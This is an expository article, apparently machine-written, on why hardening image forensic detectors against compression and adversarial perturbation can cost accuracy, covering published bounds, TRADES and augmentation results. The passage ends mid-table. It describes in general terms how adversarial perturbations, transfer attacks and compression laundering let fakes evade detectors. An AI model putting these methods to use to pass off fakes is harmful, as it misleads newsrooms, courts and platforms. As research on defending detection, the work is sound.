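# The trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image forensic classifiers

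## What forensic classifiers detect, what disturbs them and how they are scored

An image forensic classifier, or detector, is a model that uses the traces cameras, editing software and image generators leave in a picture's pixels to label it as real or fake. A fake may be an altered photograph, a face swapped onto another person's body, or a picture generated from a written prompt. Social platforms can use detectors to label or remove fakes, and newsrooms, courts and identity-check services have their own reasons to want them.

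A new detector usually classifies the test images that accompany it with near-perfect accuracy. Its accuracy drops, often sharply, when images have been compressed, resized or deliberately altered to escape detection. Developers can harden a detector against such changes, for instance by training it on images that contain them, but this sometimes lowers its accuracy on images without such changes. This is the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In published experiments, the loss ranges from none to a total collapse in accuracy.

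### Traces in the pixels

Most of the traces have little to do with what a picture shows. For example, a camera sensor adds a faint grain to every photograph, and software can isolate this grain by subtracting an estimate of the picture's smooth content. The result, called the noise residual, contains sensor patterns in a real photograph and marks left by the generator in a synthetic one. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) uses a pretrained network, Noiseprint++, to produce a map of each image's residual, which the detector then analyzes.

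Generators also leave regular patterns in their images. They typically build a picture on a coarse grid and enlarge it to full size (upsampling), which repeats a weak texture at fixed intervals. People can't see this texture, but a Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves from coarse to fine, shows it as sharp peaks in the frequency spectrum. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, describe such peaks both in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of generators, and in diffusion models, a newer family that starts from noise and removes it in steps. The peaks are less useful for detecting diffusion images, in which Yan et al. (2026), in *LoRC*, note that frequency patterns are substantially weaker.

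In a face swap, most of the picture is a genuine photograph, and the evidence is where the new face meets the old head. Software smooths this blending boundary, but the grain, sharpness and skin texture on either side still come from different sources. *Deepfake Media Forensics*, a survey by Amerini, Barni and colleagues (2024), notes that the inner and outer parts of a swapped face belong to different people, so their textures differ.

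Reconstruction error works differently, since it requires no training on real and fake examples. Many current generators compose a picture as a compact code and turn the code into pixels with a decoder. A matching encoder goes the other way. If $x$ is an image, $E$ the encoder, $D$ the decoder and $d$ a measure of visual difference, the detector computes

$$\Delta(x) = d\big(x,\, D(E(x))\big).$$

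An image that this decoder produced is almost unchanged after the round trip, whereas a photograph is slightly distorted, so a low error points to a fake. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) explain in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that the finest detail in the image influences this error most. Many of the other traces are also found in the fine detail.

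All this evidence is faint compared with the image's content. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva showed this by turning real photographs partly into noise and having a diffusion model rebuild them. Most of the copies showed the same scene as the original, but the detector's score moved steadily towards "fake" as the process went further. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, compared a forensic detector with an ordinary classifier of objects and animals and found that changes roughly ten times smaller were enough to fool the forensic detector.

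### Ordinary processing and adversarial examples

JPEG compression rounds away fine detail, shrinking an image merges neighbouring pixels, and blurring averages them. These operations leave the scene recognisable but weaken the forensic traces. Most shared images go through at least one of them, because social networks compress and shrink uploads to save bandwidth and storage. Amerini and colleagues describe an early study in which GAN images uploaded to Twitter kept their visual quality while their forensic traces weakened. According to Carlini and Farid, resizing, cropping or recompression often reduces the share of fakes that a detector catches by more than ten percentage points.

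An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model mislabels it. Researchers state the size of the change as a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255, for example, allows a change of up to eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the detector's internals. Black-box attacks, made without that access, are possible because an image that fools one detector often fools others too, a property known as transferability.

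A forger can also compress or blur an image deliberately, which forensic researchers call laundering. The result may be indistinguishable from an image that a platform compressed, and the usual remedy for both is augmentation, which means training on randomly processed images. Adversarial examples need a different remedy.

### Error rates, thresholds and AUROC

A detector gives each image a score, and whoever runs it chooses a threshold. Images that score at or above the threshold count as fake. In an invented example, a detector checks 1,000 images, 900 real and 100 fake, and then checks them again after somebody has perturbed the fakes.

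| Images | Labelled real | Labelled fake | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 real, untouched | 882 | 18 | false alarm rate 2% |
| 100 fake, untouched | 10 | 90 | miss rate 10% |
| The same 100 fakes, perturbed | 60 | 40 | miss rate 60% |

Clean accuracy is the share of correct labels when nobody has perturbed the images to affect the detector. Here the detector correctly labels 882 real images and 90 fakes out of 1,000 images, or 97.2%. Robust accuracy is the same share after a stated perturbation, which reduces the number of fakes caught to 40 and accuracy to 92.2%. Accuracy falls by only five points, but the miss rate, the share of fakes that the detector passes as real, rises from 10% to 60%. The false alarm rate, the share of real images that it flags, stays the same because the real images are unchanged. A program that labelled every picture real would reach 90% accuracy on this set,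 so the two error rates are far more informative than accuracy when fakes are rare.

Both rates depend on the threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested detectors on 9,115 real smartphone photographs, setting each threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate on another image collection. The detector UnivFD flagged 0.2% of the photographs as fake when that collection held older GAN images, and 39.1% when it held modern generated images. At the threshold that gave 0.2%, it caught almost none of the modern fakes.

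Published accuracies can hide this difficulty. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), for instance, reports accuracy at the threshold that best separates real from fake images in the test set. Finding that threshold requires already knowing which test images are fake.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) avoids the choice. It is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real image:

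$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{fake}}) > s(x_{\text{real}})\big),$$

where $s$ is the detector's score. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every real image scores higher than every fake. Demchenko and colleagues use it because reconstruction-based detectors come with no threshold of their own.

AUROC does not show how many fakes a detector misses at a particular false-alarm rate. If 5% of real photographs, perhaps the heavily retouched ones, score higher than every fake and the other 95% score lower, the AUROC is 0.95. But a newsroom that tolerates false alarms on only 1% of real photographs has to set its threshold above every fake's score, so it misses all of them. If it tolerates false alarms on 5%, the same detector can catch every fake.

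Real detectors show milder versions of this. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on *REALIS*, a collection of 1.43 million real and generated images. The detector DMID reached an AUROC of about 0.92 on one generator's images but caught only 35% of them at its default threshold, where it flagged under 1% of real images. A lower threshold would catch more, but the AUROC alone does not show how many more real images it would flag. Another detector, LASTED, had an AUROC of 0.81 and a catch rate of 12%.

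For this reason *Towards Universal GAN Image Detection* (2021) gives the share of fakes caught at fixed false alarm rates of 10% and 1% alongside AUROC. The two measures can rank detectors differently. On the modern images in von Stryk and Keuper's test, the detector with the best AUROC, 0.624, caught 1.7% of fakes at a 1% false alarm rate. IAPL, with an AUROC of 0.505, caught 3.8%, the most of the twelve detectors tested. Neither detector is of much practical use.

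### How far scores fall under disturbance

Gushchin and colleagues put images through random chains of operations such as blur, recompression and noise to imitate what happens to images online. Average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.60. Ordinary processing does not account for the whole fall, because the chains included some adversarial perturbations and the images often received invisible watermarks. Detectors that did well on clean images tended to do well on processed ones, but their ranking could change. The detector DMID beat another detector, UFD, on clean images, but after processing UFD had an AUROC of about 0.76 and DMID 0.63.

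The difference may be partly due to which traces a detector uses. UFD takes its features from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images for general use. Cozzolino and colleagues found that detectors of this type rely mainly on low-to-middle frequencies, which compression and resizing damage less than the finest detail. The one they built held up well under JPEG compression and resizing, and failed noticeably only under strong blur or noise.

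A detector's ability to withstand compression gives little assurance that it can withstand an adversary. The main detector that Carlini and Farid attacked in 2020 was trained on blurred and compressed images, and its AUROC stayed above 0.94 when they blurred or compressed the test images. In the white-box setting, they reduced the AUROC to 0.0005 by changing only the lowest-order bit of pixels, a single step of brightness. In the black-box setting, with no access to the detector, they still reduced it from about 0.95 to 0.22. An AUROC of 0.22 is worse than chance, because it means that the detector usually rates a perturbed fake as more genuine than a real image. Fakes were also easier to pass off as real than real images were to pass off as fake. Changing the lowest bit in 1% of pixels was enough for half the fakes, while half the real images required changes to nearly 7%.

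These detectors date from the GAN era. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether newer ones are more robust, using a public benchmark of 216,000 adversarial images with perturbation budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. It attacked each of seven detectors without access to that detector. At 16/255, the AUROC of two detectors fell from 0.99 on clean images to 0.13 and 0.26. The AUROC of three detectors that used the foundation model CLIP fell to between 0.02 and 0.12, although this type copes best with compression.

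They then ran the finished benchmark on five recent detectors that had not been used to build it. DDA, which had the best clean score, fell from 0.93 to 0.34, while DDD fell only from 0.89 to 0.67, so a good clean score did not imply robustness. Two commercial services also did worse on perturbed images. Sightengine recognised 66% of the untouched fakes and none of the perturbed ones, though this trial used only 50 fakes.

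Random noise within the same budgets lowered AUROC by at most 16% of its clean value, against 65% to 87% for the adversarial perturbations, so the size of the change alone does not explain the damage. These figures still call for some caution, because Eddoubi and colleagues perturbed real images as well as fakes, which lowers AUROC more than attacking fakes alone. They also do not describe their perturbations as imperceptible, and at 16/255 the structural change is clearly measurable. JPEG compression after the attack restored part of the lost performance, mostly in the CLIP-based detectors. The benchmark is best used to screen for weakness, since a detector that fails it is not robust, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack tailored to that detector.

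### The adversarial training objective

The most direct response is adversarial training, in which developers train the detector on adversarial examples made from its own training images. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2018, as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

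The detector $f_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$ and returns a score between 0 and 1. The pair $(x,y)$ is an image and its true label, 1 for fake and 0 for real. Training examples come from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image. Its size $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value, may not exceed the budget $\epsilon$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the score moves away from the true label.

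The inner maximisation finds, for each image, the permitted change that most increases the detector's loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on these changed images. Training alternates between the two steps. The inner step is approximate because it is infeasible to search every possible perturbation. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives ordinary training. Augmentation draws its disturbances at random instead of searching for the worst one.

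Adversarial training does make attacks on object recognition less effective. One explanation, which Amerini and colleagues report, is that it forces a model to rely on robust features, possibly ones tied to the meaning of the picture, such as the shape of an animal. They leave open whether forensics has equivalent features, and Carlini and Farid doubted that adversarial training alone would make a detector meaningfully robust. Their doubt is reasonable because, if the evidence that separates a fake from a photograph is smaller than $\epsilon$, the inner step of the training can erase or counterfeit it. A detector that learns to ignore that evidence may then lose accuracy on clean images too.

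## Two mathematical models of why robustness can cost accuracy

A hardened detector may lose clean accuracy because its developers trained it badly, or because no detector could do better on both accuracy and robustness. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that for some tasks the loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited training data. The task they used is artificial but resembles image forensics in important ways. In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) later derived a limit for deepfake detectors. Both results matter only if the two classes are close together relative to the size of the perturbation, and researchers dispute whether real image classes are.

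### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example in the artificial task has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ numerical features. In forensic terms, +1 could stand for fake and −1 for real. The first feature is strong. It equals the label with probability $p$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, because each follows a normal distribution whose mean leans only slightly, by $\eta$, towards the label:

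$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches 99.9% of the time. If $p$ is 0.95, the average predicts the label much better than the strong feature does, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the average.

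Now suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. That is enough to move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which lowers the classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%. The attacker can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, because that takes a change of at least 1.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If $\delta$ is the clean error rate (not a perturbation, as it was in the adversarial training formula), then a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

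$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$. With $p=0.95$ the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

The factor of 19 comes from cases where the strong and weak features disagree. These make up 5% of clean examples, and the weak features are right in all but a few of them. After the attack, they make up 95% of examples, and the strong feature is right in all of them. In the remaining 5%, both kinds of feature point to the wrong label. A classifier can't distinguish clean disagreements from those the attacker created, because the two have exactly the same distribution. If it follows the strong feature in a fifth of disagreements, it loses a fifth of 5%, or one point of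 clean accuracy, and gains a fifth of 95%, or 19 points of robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this task, ordinary training gives a standard linear classifier over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it an accuracy of $p$ on both. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy here because the classifier ignores the weak features. In their experiments with real images, the effect on clean accuracy depended on the amount of training data. On handwritten digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples but reduced it with larger training sets.

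Many forensic traces resemble weak features. The texture left by upsampling and the grain in a noise residual are too faint to reveal much in a small patch, so a detector has to combine evidence from the whole picture. Consistent with this, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, found that detectors reached very high accuracy on larger images. They generated medical scans at 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side and trained several detectors on them, all of which reached that accuracy at the largest size. In the artificial task, going from 32 to 128 pixels a side would provide sixteen times as many weak features and make their average four times as reliable, enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 98%. However, the generator also made more mistakes in fine detail at higher resolution, so the number of weak features may not fully explain the result for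 the scans.

The strong feature is harder to identify. Visible mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers, are good candidates because a change of a few brightness steps does not remove them. But modern generators make few such mistakes, and Aczel and colleagues cite studies in which people told generated images from photographs with only about 62% accuracy. If 0.62 is a fair estimate of $p$, a detector that relies on such evidence alone has 62% clean accuracy and 62% robust accuracy, while one with 90% clean accuracy can have at most 16% robust accuracy. This is only a rough illustration, because software may find robust evidence that people overlook, and real traces are neither independent nor equally strong. Still, it gives a reason to expect hardening to reduce accuracy more in forensics than in object recognition, where the shape of an animal is a strong feature.

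The same analysis could also explain transferability. Classifiers that different developers train on separate samples all rely on the same weak features, so a perturbation that reverses those features fools them all. This may be why the RAID images worked so well against detectors that Eddoubi and colleagues had not used in creating the images.

### A cap on the AUROC of noise-tolerant detectors

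Saberi and colleagues divide a detector into two parts. The early part turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features, and the later part $D$ turns the features into a label. They add random noise of size $\sigma$ to the features. A detector is $(\sigma,\alpha)$-robust if its label stays the same under this noise with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for both real and fake images. A detector that labels every image real is perfectly robust by this definition, because the definition doesn't require labels to be correct.

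The bound also depends on the distance between the real images $\mathcal{R}$ and the fakes $\mathcal{F}$. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the features of the real images to make their distribution match that of the fakes. A function $\psi_\sigma$ converts this distance into a limit on how well anyone could tell the two groups apart after the noise, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For Gaussian noise it is

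$$\psi_\sigma(W) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The cap is then

$$\text{AUROC} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\psi_\sigma(W) - \frac{\psi_\sigma(W)^2}{2}\right) + \frac{1+2\alpha-2\alpha^2}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

The proof has three steps. First, noise spreads each image's features into a cloud, and if the real and fake images start out close together, their clouds overlap. Second, the overlap limits how many noisy fakes a detector can catch at each false alarm rate, and adding up this limit over all false alarm rates caps the AUROC on noisy images. Third, a detector that rarely changes its label under noise can't do much better on clean images than on noisy ones, so nearly the same cap applies to its clean AUROC.

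With $\alpha$ at 1%, the formula gives these values:

| Distance between real and fake images, $W/\sigma$ | $\psi_\sigma(W)$ | Highest possible clean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

Once the distance exceeds about 2.6 times the noise, the cap passes 1 and no longer restricts anything. Only the ratio of distance to noise matters, so a detector whose features are all ten times larger has ten times the distance between classes and can tolerate ten times the noise, but is no better. The distance also depends on the early layers, so a detector with different features may have a different cap on the same images. The proof also has a gap. The definition of robustness concerns labels at a single threshold, but AUROC covers all thresholds, so the proof holds only if the detector is equally stable at each of them.

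Saberi and colleagues tested the prediction on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated face videos. They took frames altered by two methods: FaceSwap, which uses conventional computer graphics, and DeepFakes, which uses machine learning. The FaceSwap training set had 4,316 original and 3,529 manipulated faces, and the test set, which showed different people, had 1,059 original and 1,857 manipulated faces. They froze the early layers of two common networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and trained the remaining layers with varying amounts of noise added to the features. They then measured how much noise each detector could tolerate before more than 1% of its labels changed.

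Detectors that tolerated more noise had lower AUROC for both networks and both kinds of manipulation. This supports the direction of the theorem but not the size of the cap, since no value of $W$ is reported for these detectors. Because the early layers stayed fixed, the experiment can't show whether a detector could learn features that keep real and fake faces further apart.

The theorem and the experiment don't directly concern adversarial examples, because their noise is random and affects features rather than pixels. In the RAID tests, random noise did far less damage than adversarial perturbations within the same budgets. Saberi and colleagues showed that tiny changes to the pixels of a face-swap image can move its features a long way, so one can't convert a tolerance of $\sigma$ into a perturbation budget such as 8/255.

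### TRADES and the weight between the two errors

Developers who accept some loss of clean accuracy still have to decide how much. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give them a way to set the balance. They split the robust error, the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under the worst permitted perturbation, into two parts:

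$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}.$$

The natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of clean images that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to change the label. The robust error is their sum, so a detector with a natural error of 3% and a boundary error of 40% has a robust error of 43%.

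One of their examples shows how badly the two parts can conflict. All images lie along a line, which is cut into strips of width $\epsilon$ that are alternately real and fake. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can move any image into a strip with the other label. A classifier that calls everything fake has a natural error of 50% and a robust error of 50%, so it is more robust even though it ignores the image. In forensics, this would correspond to a generator whose fakes all lie within the perturbation budget of some genuine photograph. Adversarial training has made some detectors of fully generated images collapse.

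Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term in the TRADES objective is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second measures how far a permitted perturbation can move the classifier's output from its output on the clean image, whatever the true label. The weight $1/\lambda$ on the second term controls the balance between the two. Standard adversarial training offers no such direct control because it has no separate term for clean images.

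Zhang and colleagues varied this weight on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with a budget of about 8/255:

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight increased, each additional point of robust accuracy came with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 added 18 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On handwritten digits, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because digits are easier to classify, which implies that a developer can't assume the loss measured on one task will be the same on another.

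### The objection that image classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in ordinary image classification. If every image of one class differs from every image of another by at least $2r$, a classifier can give each image the label of the nearest class. A perturbation smaller than $r$ never brings an image closer to the wrong class, so this classifier is right on every image, perturbed or not. They then measured the distances in four datasets, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1:

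| Dataset | Usual budget $\epsilon$ | Needed distance, $2\epsilon$ | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

The distances are large enough in all four, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in the last two. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, however, the classes overlap, and the theorem applies only to budgets of at least $2\eta$. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that the task does not describe real image data.

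They blame training methods instead. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images but only 83.5% on new ones, and robust accuracy was 50 points lower on new images than on training images. This is overfitting, so they tried dropout, a common remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training. On house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES model from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both improved, at least part of the original loss was avoidable, but some of it remained. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy on the house numbers, and on CIFAR-10 the best clean accuracy of any robust model with dropout was about seven points below that of ordinary training.

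Yang and colleagues leave two gaps that are more serious in forensics. They acknowledge that they measured distances within datasets, not among all possible images. They also proved only that an accurate and robust classifier exists, which does not give developers a way to train one.

### Whether real and generated images are far apart

Repeating the measurement on real and generated images would reveal very little. Any two pictures of different scenes differ by much more than 8/255 at some pixel, even if both are photographs, so a forensic dataset would almost certainly pass the test just because its pictures show different things. The relevant distance is between a fake and the most similar photograph that a camera could have taken, and that photograph is probably not in the dataset. This problem matters less for cats and dogs, since no change of 8/255 turns a picture of a dog into one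 that people would call a cat.

Clean accuracy depends on how much the classes overlap, so it can be high even when the classes are too close together for high robust accuracy. Suppose a generator produced only even brightness values, while cameras produced both even and odd ones. A detector could separate the two almost perfectly, but changing pixels by a single brightness step would make any fake look like a camera's output to it. A detector hardened against such changes would have to ignore this evidence altogether.

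The success of attacks on current detectors doesn't show that the classes are close, either, because a fragile detector may just have put its boundary in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that had a robust accuracy of 0%, although its classes were well separated.

Better generators could eventually close the distance between real and generated images completely. Aczel and colleagues prove that if generated images have exactly the same distribution as real ones, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common class. There is then no trade-off, because clean accuracy is also no better than guessing. If the distributions differ, the share of fakes that a detector catches can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance, a measure of how little the two distributions overlap. If this distance were 0.3, a detector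 with a 1% false alarm rate could catch at most 31% of fakes. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) sets out this limit but argues that detection will remain possible because a gap between real and generated images persists. That is a hypothesis, and a persistent gap can still be smaller than the perturbation budget, as in the example of the even brightness values.

Current generators seem far from perfect. When Aczel and colleagues trained small diffusion generators on 19 image collections, their best detector exceeded 99% accuracy on 14 of them. Those images were tiny, but Gushchin and colleagues got similar results with 42 modern text-to-image generators. Detectors trained on their REALIS collection reached an AUROC of up to 0.985 on clean test images.

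A closer resemblance in content and quality also doesn't make images much harder to detect. Gushchin and colleagues built a harder test by keeping only the kinds of images that were about equally common among real and generated pictures, judged by features such as subject, composition and visual quality. This lowered the average AUROC of existing detectors only from 0.826 to 0.809. Restricting the test to the hardest generators then lowered it to 0.723. They point out that traces in the pixels may still separate images that match in every other respect. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in video, where higher quality does not reliably make generated video harder to detect and often makes it easier to detect for detectors trained on high-quality generators.

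So generators appear to be removing visible mistakes faster than faint traces. In the first model, this corresponds to $p$ falling while the weak features remain informative, which keeps clean accuracy high but means that robustness requires giving up more accuracy. Yang and colleagues' objection would still hold for any kind of fake whose traces are larger than the perturbation budget. Image quality is a poor guide to whether traces exceed that budget, and signal-to-noise measurements on reconstruction-based detectors provide more direct evidence.

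## Training on blurred and JPEG-compressed images

Augmentation is the usual way to make a detector robust to compression, blur and resizing. It can raise accuracy even on untouched images, but it can also make a detector nearly useless against certain kinds of fake. An early experiment that detection researchers still use as a reference point showed both effects.

### One detector and eleven kinds of fake

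In 2019, a detector trained to recognise one GAN's images usually failed on another's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, tried to build one that worked on generators absent from its training data. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on 720,000 images, half of them photographs and half generated by a single GAN, ProGAN. They then tested it on new ProGAN images and on ten other kinds of fake. Five came from other GANs. The other five came from CRN and IMLE, which turn maps of a scene's layout into pictures; SITD, which brightens photographs taken in the dark; SAN, which enlarges small photographs; and DeepFake, which swaps faces in video.

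They trained five versions of the detector. The first had no blurred or compressed training images. The second had a random amount of blur on half of them, and the third had JPEG compression on half, at a random quality between 30 and 100 (the best). The last two used both blur and compression, applying each with a probability of 50% in one version and 10% in the other. The test images had no added blur or compression, so the results measure clean performance. They are given as average precision (AP), the share of flagged images that are fake, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. Chance is 50% and a perfect score is 100%.

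| Source of fakes | No augmentation | Blur | JPEG | Both, 50% | Both, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 84.5 |
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 96.8 | 93.5 |
| StarGAN | 100 | 100 | 91.8 | 95.4 | 98.2 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 74.7 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 89.5 |
| CRN | 93.5 | 66.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
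| IMLE | 90.3 | 66.7 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| SITD | 96.2 | 99.6 | 88.7 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
| SAN (enlarged photographs) | 93.6 | 53.7 | 78.1 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepFake (face swaps) | 98.2 | 95.1 | 88.1 | 66.3 | 89.0 |
| Mean | 90.1 | 84.4 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 92.6 |

Augmentation did not lower AP on ProGAN, the generator in the training set. On GauGAN, blur and compression at 50% probability raised AP from 67.0% to 98.1%, although the test images had neither. The same training lowered AP from 93.6% to 63.9% on enlarged photographs (SAN) and from 98.2% to 66.3% on face swaps (DeepFake). These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the mean rose only from 90.1% to 90.8%. Without SAN and DeepFake it would have risen from 88.8% to 96.5%, so the average benefit of augmentation depends heavily on which fakes a benchmark includes.

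Wang and colleagues also blurred and compressed the test images. The detector trained without augmentation got worse on every kind of fake, and the one trained with both blur and compression was usually the best or close to it. Enlarged photographs were again an exception, because the detector trained without augmentation was still the best on them.

Augmentation also gave weaker protection against operations that were not used in training. The 10% version correctly classified 83.6% of 2,000 real and StyleGAN faces from a website that stores its images as JPEGs. Its accuracy fell to 74.9% when Wang and colleagues shrank the faces before testing, which they had not done in training. Augmentation did not protect against adversarial perturbations either, as Carlini and Farid showed by attacking the same detector.

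A classifier can also have a high AP but a badly placed threshold. The 10% version had an AP of 89.0% on face swaps, but its accuracy at the threshold it learned in training was only 53.5%, barely better than chance. The best possible threshold would have raised its accuracy to 80.7%.

### What blur and compression remove

Blur weakens the fine waves in a picture more than the coarse ones. Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the strength of a wave that repeats every $T$ pixels by

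$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/T^2}.$$

With a blur of $\sigma=1$, a texture that repeats every two pixels keeps under 1% of its strength, while one that repeats every eight pixels keeps 73%. With $\sigma=3$, the strongest blur in the 2019 experiment, the eight-pixel texture keeps only 6%, but one that repeats every 32 pixels keeps 84%.

JPEG compression divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is usually larger for finer patterns. Faint, fine texture rounds to zero, but stronger detail, such as a sharp edge, survives.

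A detector that relies on a faint two-pixel texture will therefore fail on much of an augmented training set, so training pushes it towards coarser traces. ProGAN images evidently contain some, because detection of them stayed at 100% even after Wang and colleagues processed the test images. Once the coarser traces are enough to identify every ProGAN image, training does little to preserve the detector's use of the fine ones. Relying on coarser traces helps with GauGAN if its images share them, but not with SAN, which starts from a genuine photograph and adds only fine detail. Wang and colleagues give this as the likely reason that detection got worse on SAN's enlarged photographs.

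The same reasoning may explain why augmenting fewer images reduced performance less. By the formula, blur at a 50% rate leaves the two-pixel texture with at least a tenth of its strength in about 61% of training images. At a 10% rate, this rises to 92%, so a detector can still learn much from the texture. The detector trained at the 10% rate did better than the one trained at 50% on both enlarged photographs and face swaps, but on enlarged photographs it still scored 23 points below the detector trained without augmentation.

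But the loss of fine detail can't explain all the results in the table. Blur alone lowered AP on CRN and IMLE images to about 67%, but blur and compression together raised it to about 99%. On face swaps, blur alone lowered AP by 3 points and compression alone by 10, but the two together lowered it by 32. Wang and colleagues could not find a clear reason for the drop on face swaps. Their table gives one figure per setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

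### Compression tests in 2025 and 2026

Most newer detectors still fail under strong compression when trained on images from an old generator. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, retrained eleven detectors on ProGAN images and tested them on 25 collections, most of them from other generators. They then repeated the test with every image compressed at JPEG quality 50. In the table, CNNDetection is Wang and colleagues' method, and CLIPDetection is the detector that other papers call UnivFD.

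| Detector | Fakes caught, clean | Fakes caught, JPEG | Real images correct, clean | Real images correct, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.7% | 0.8% | 65.6% | 99.5% |
| SAFE | 67.2% | 0.5% | 91.1% | 99.7% |
| NPR | 58.0% | 0.1% | 78.3% | 99.9% |
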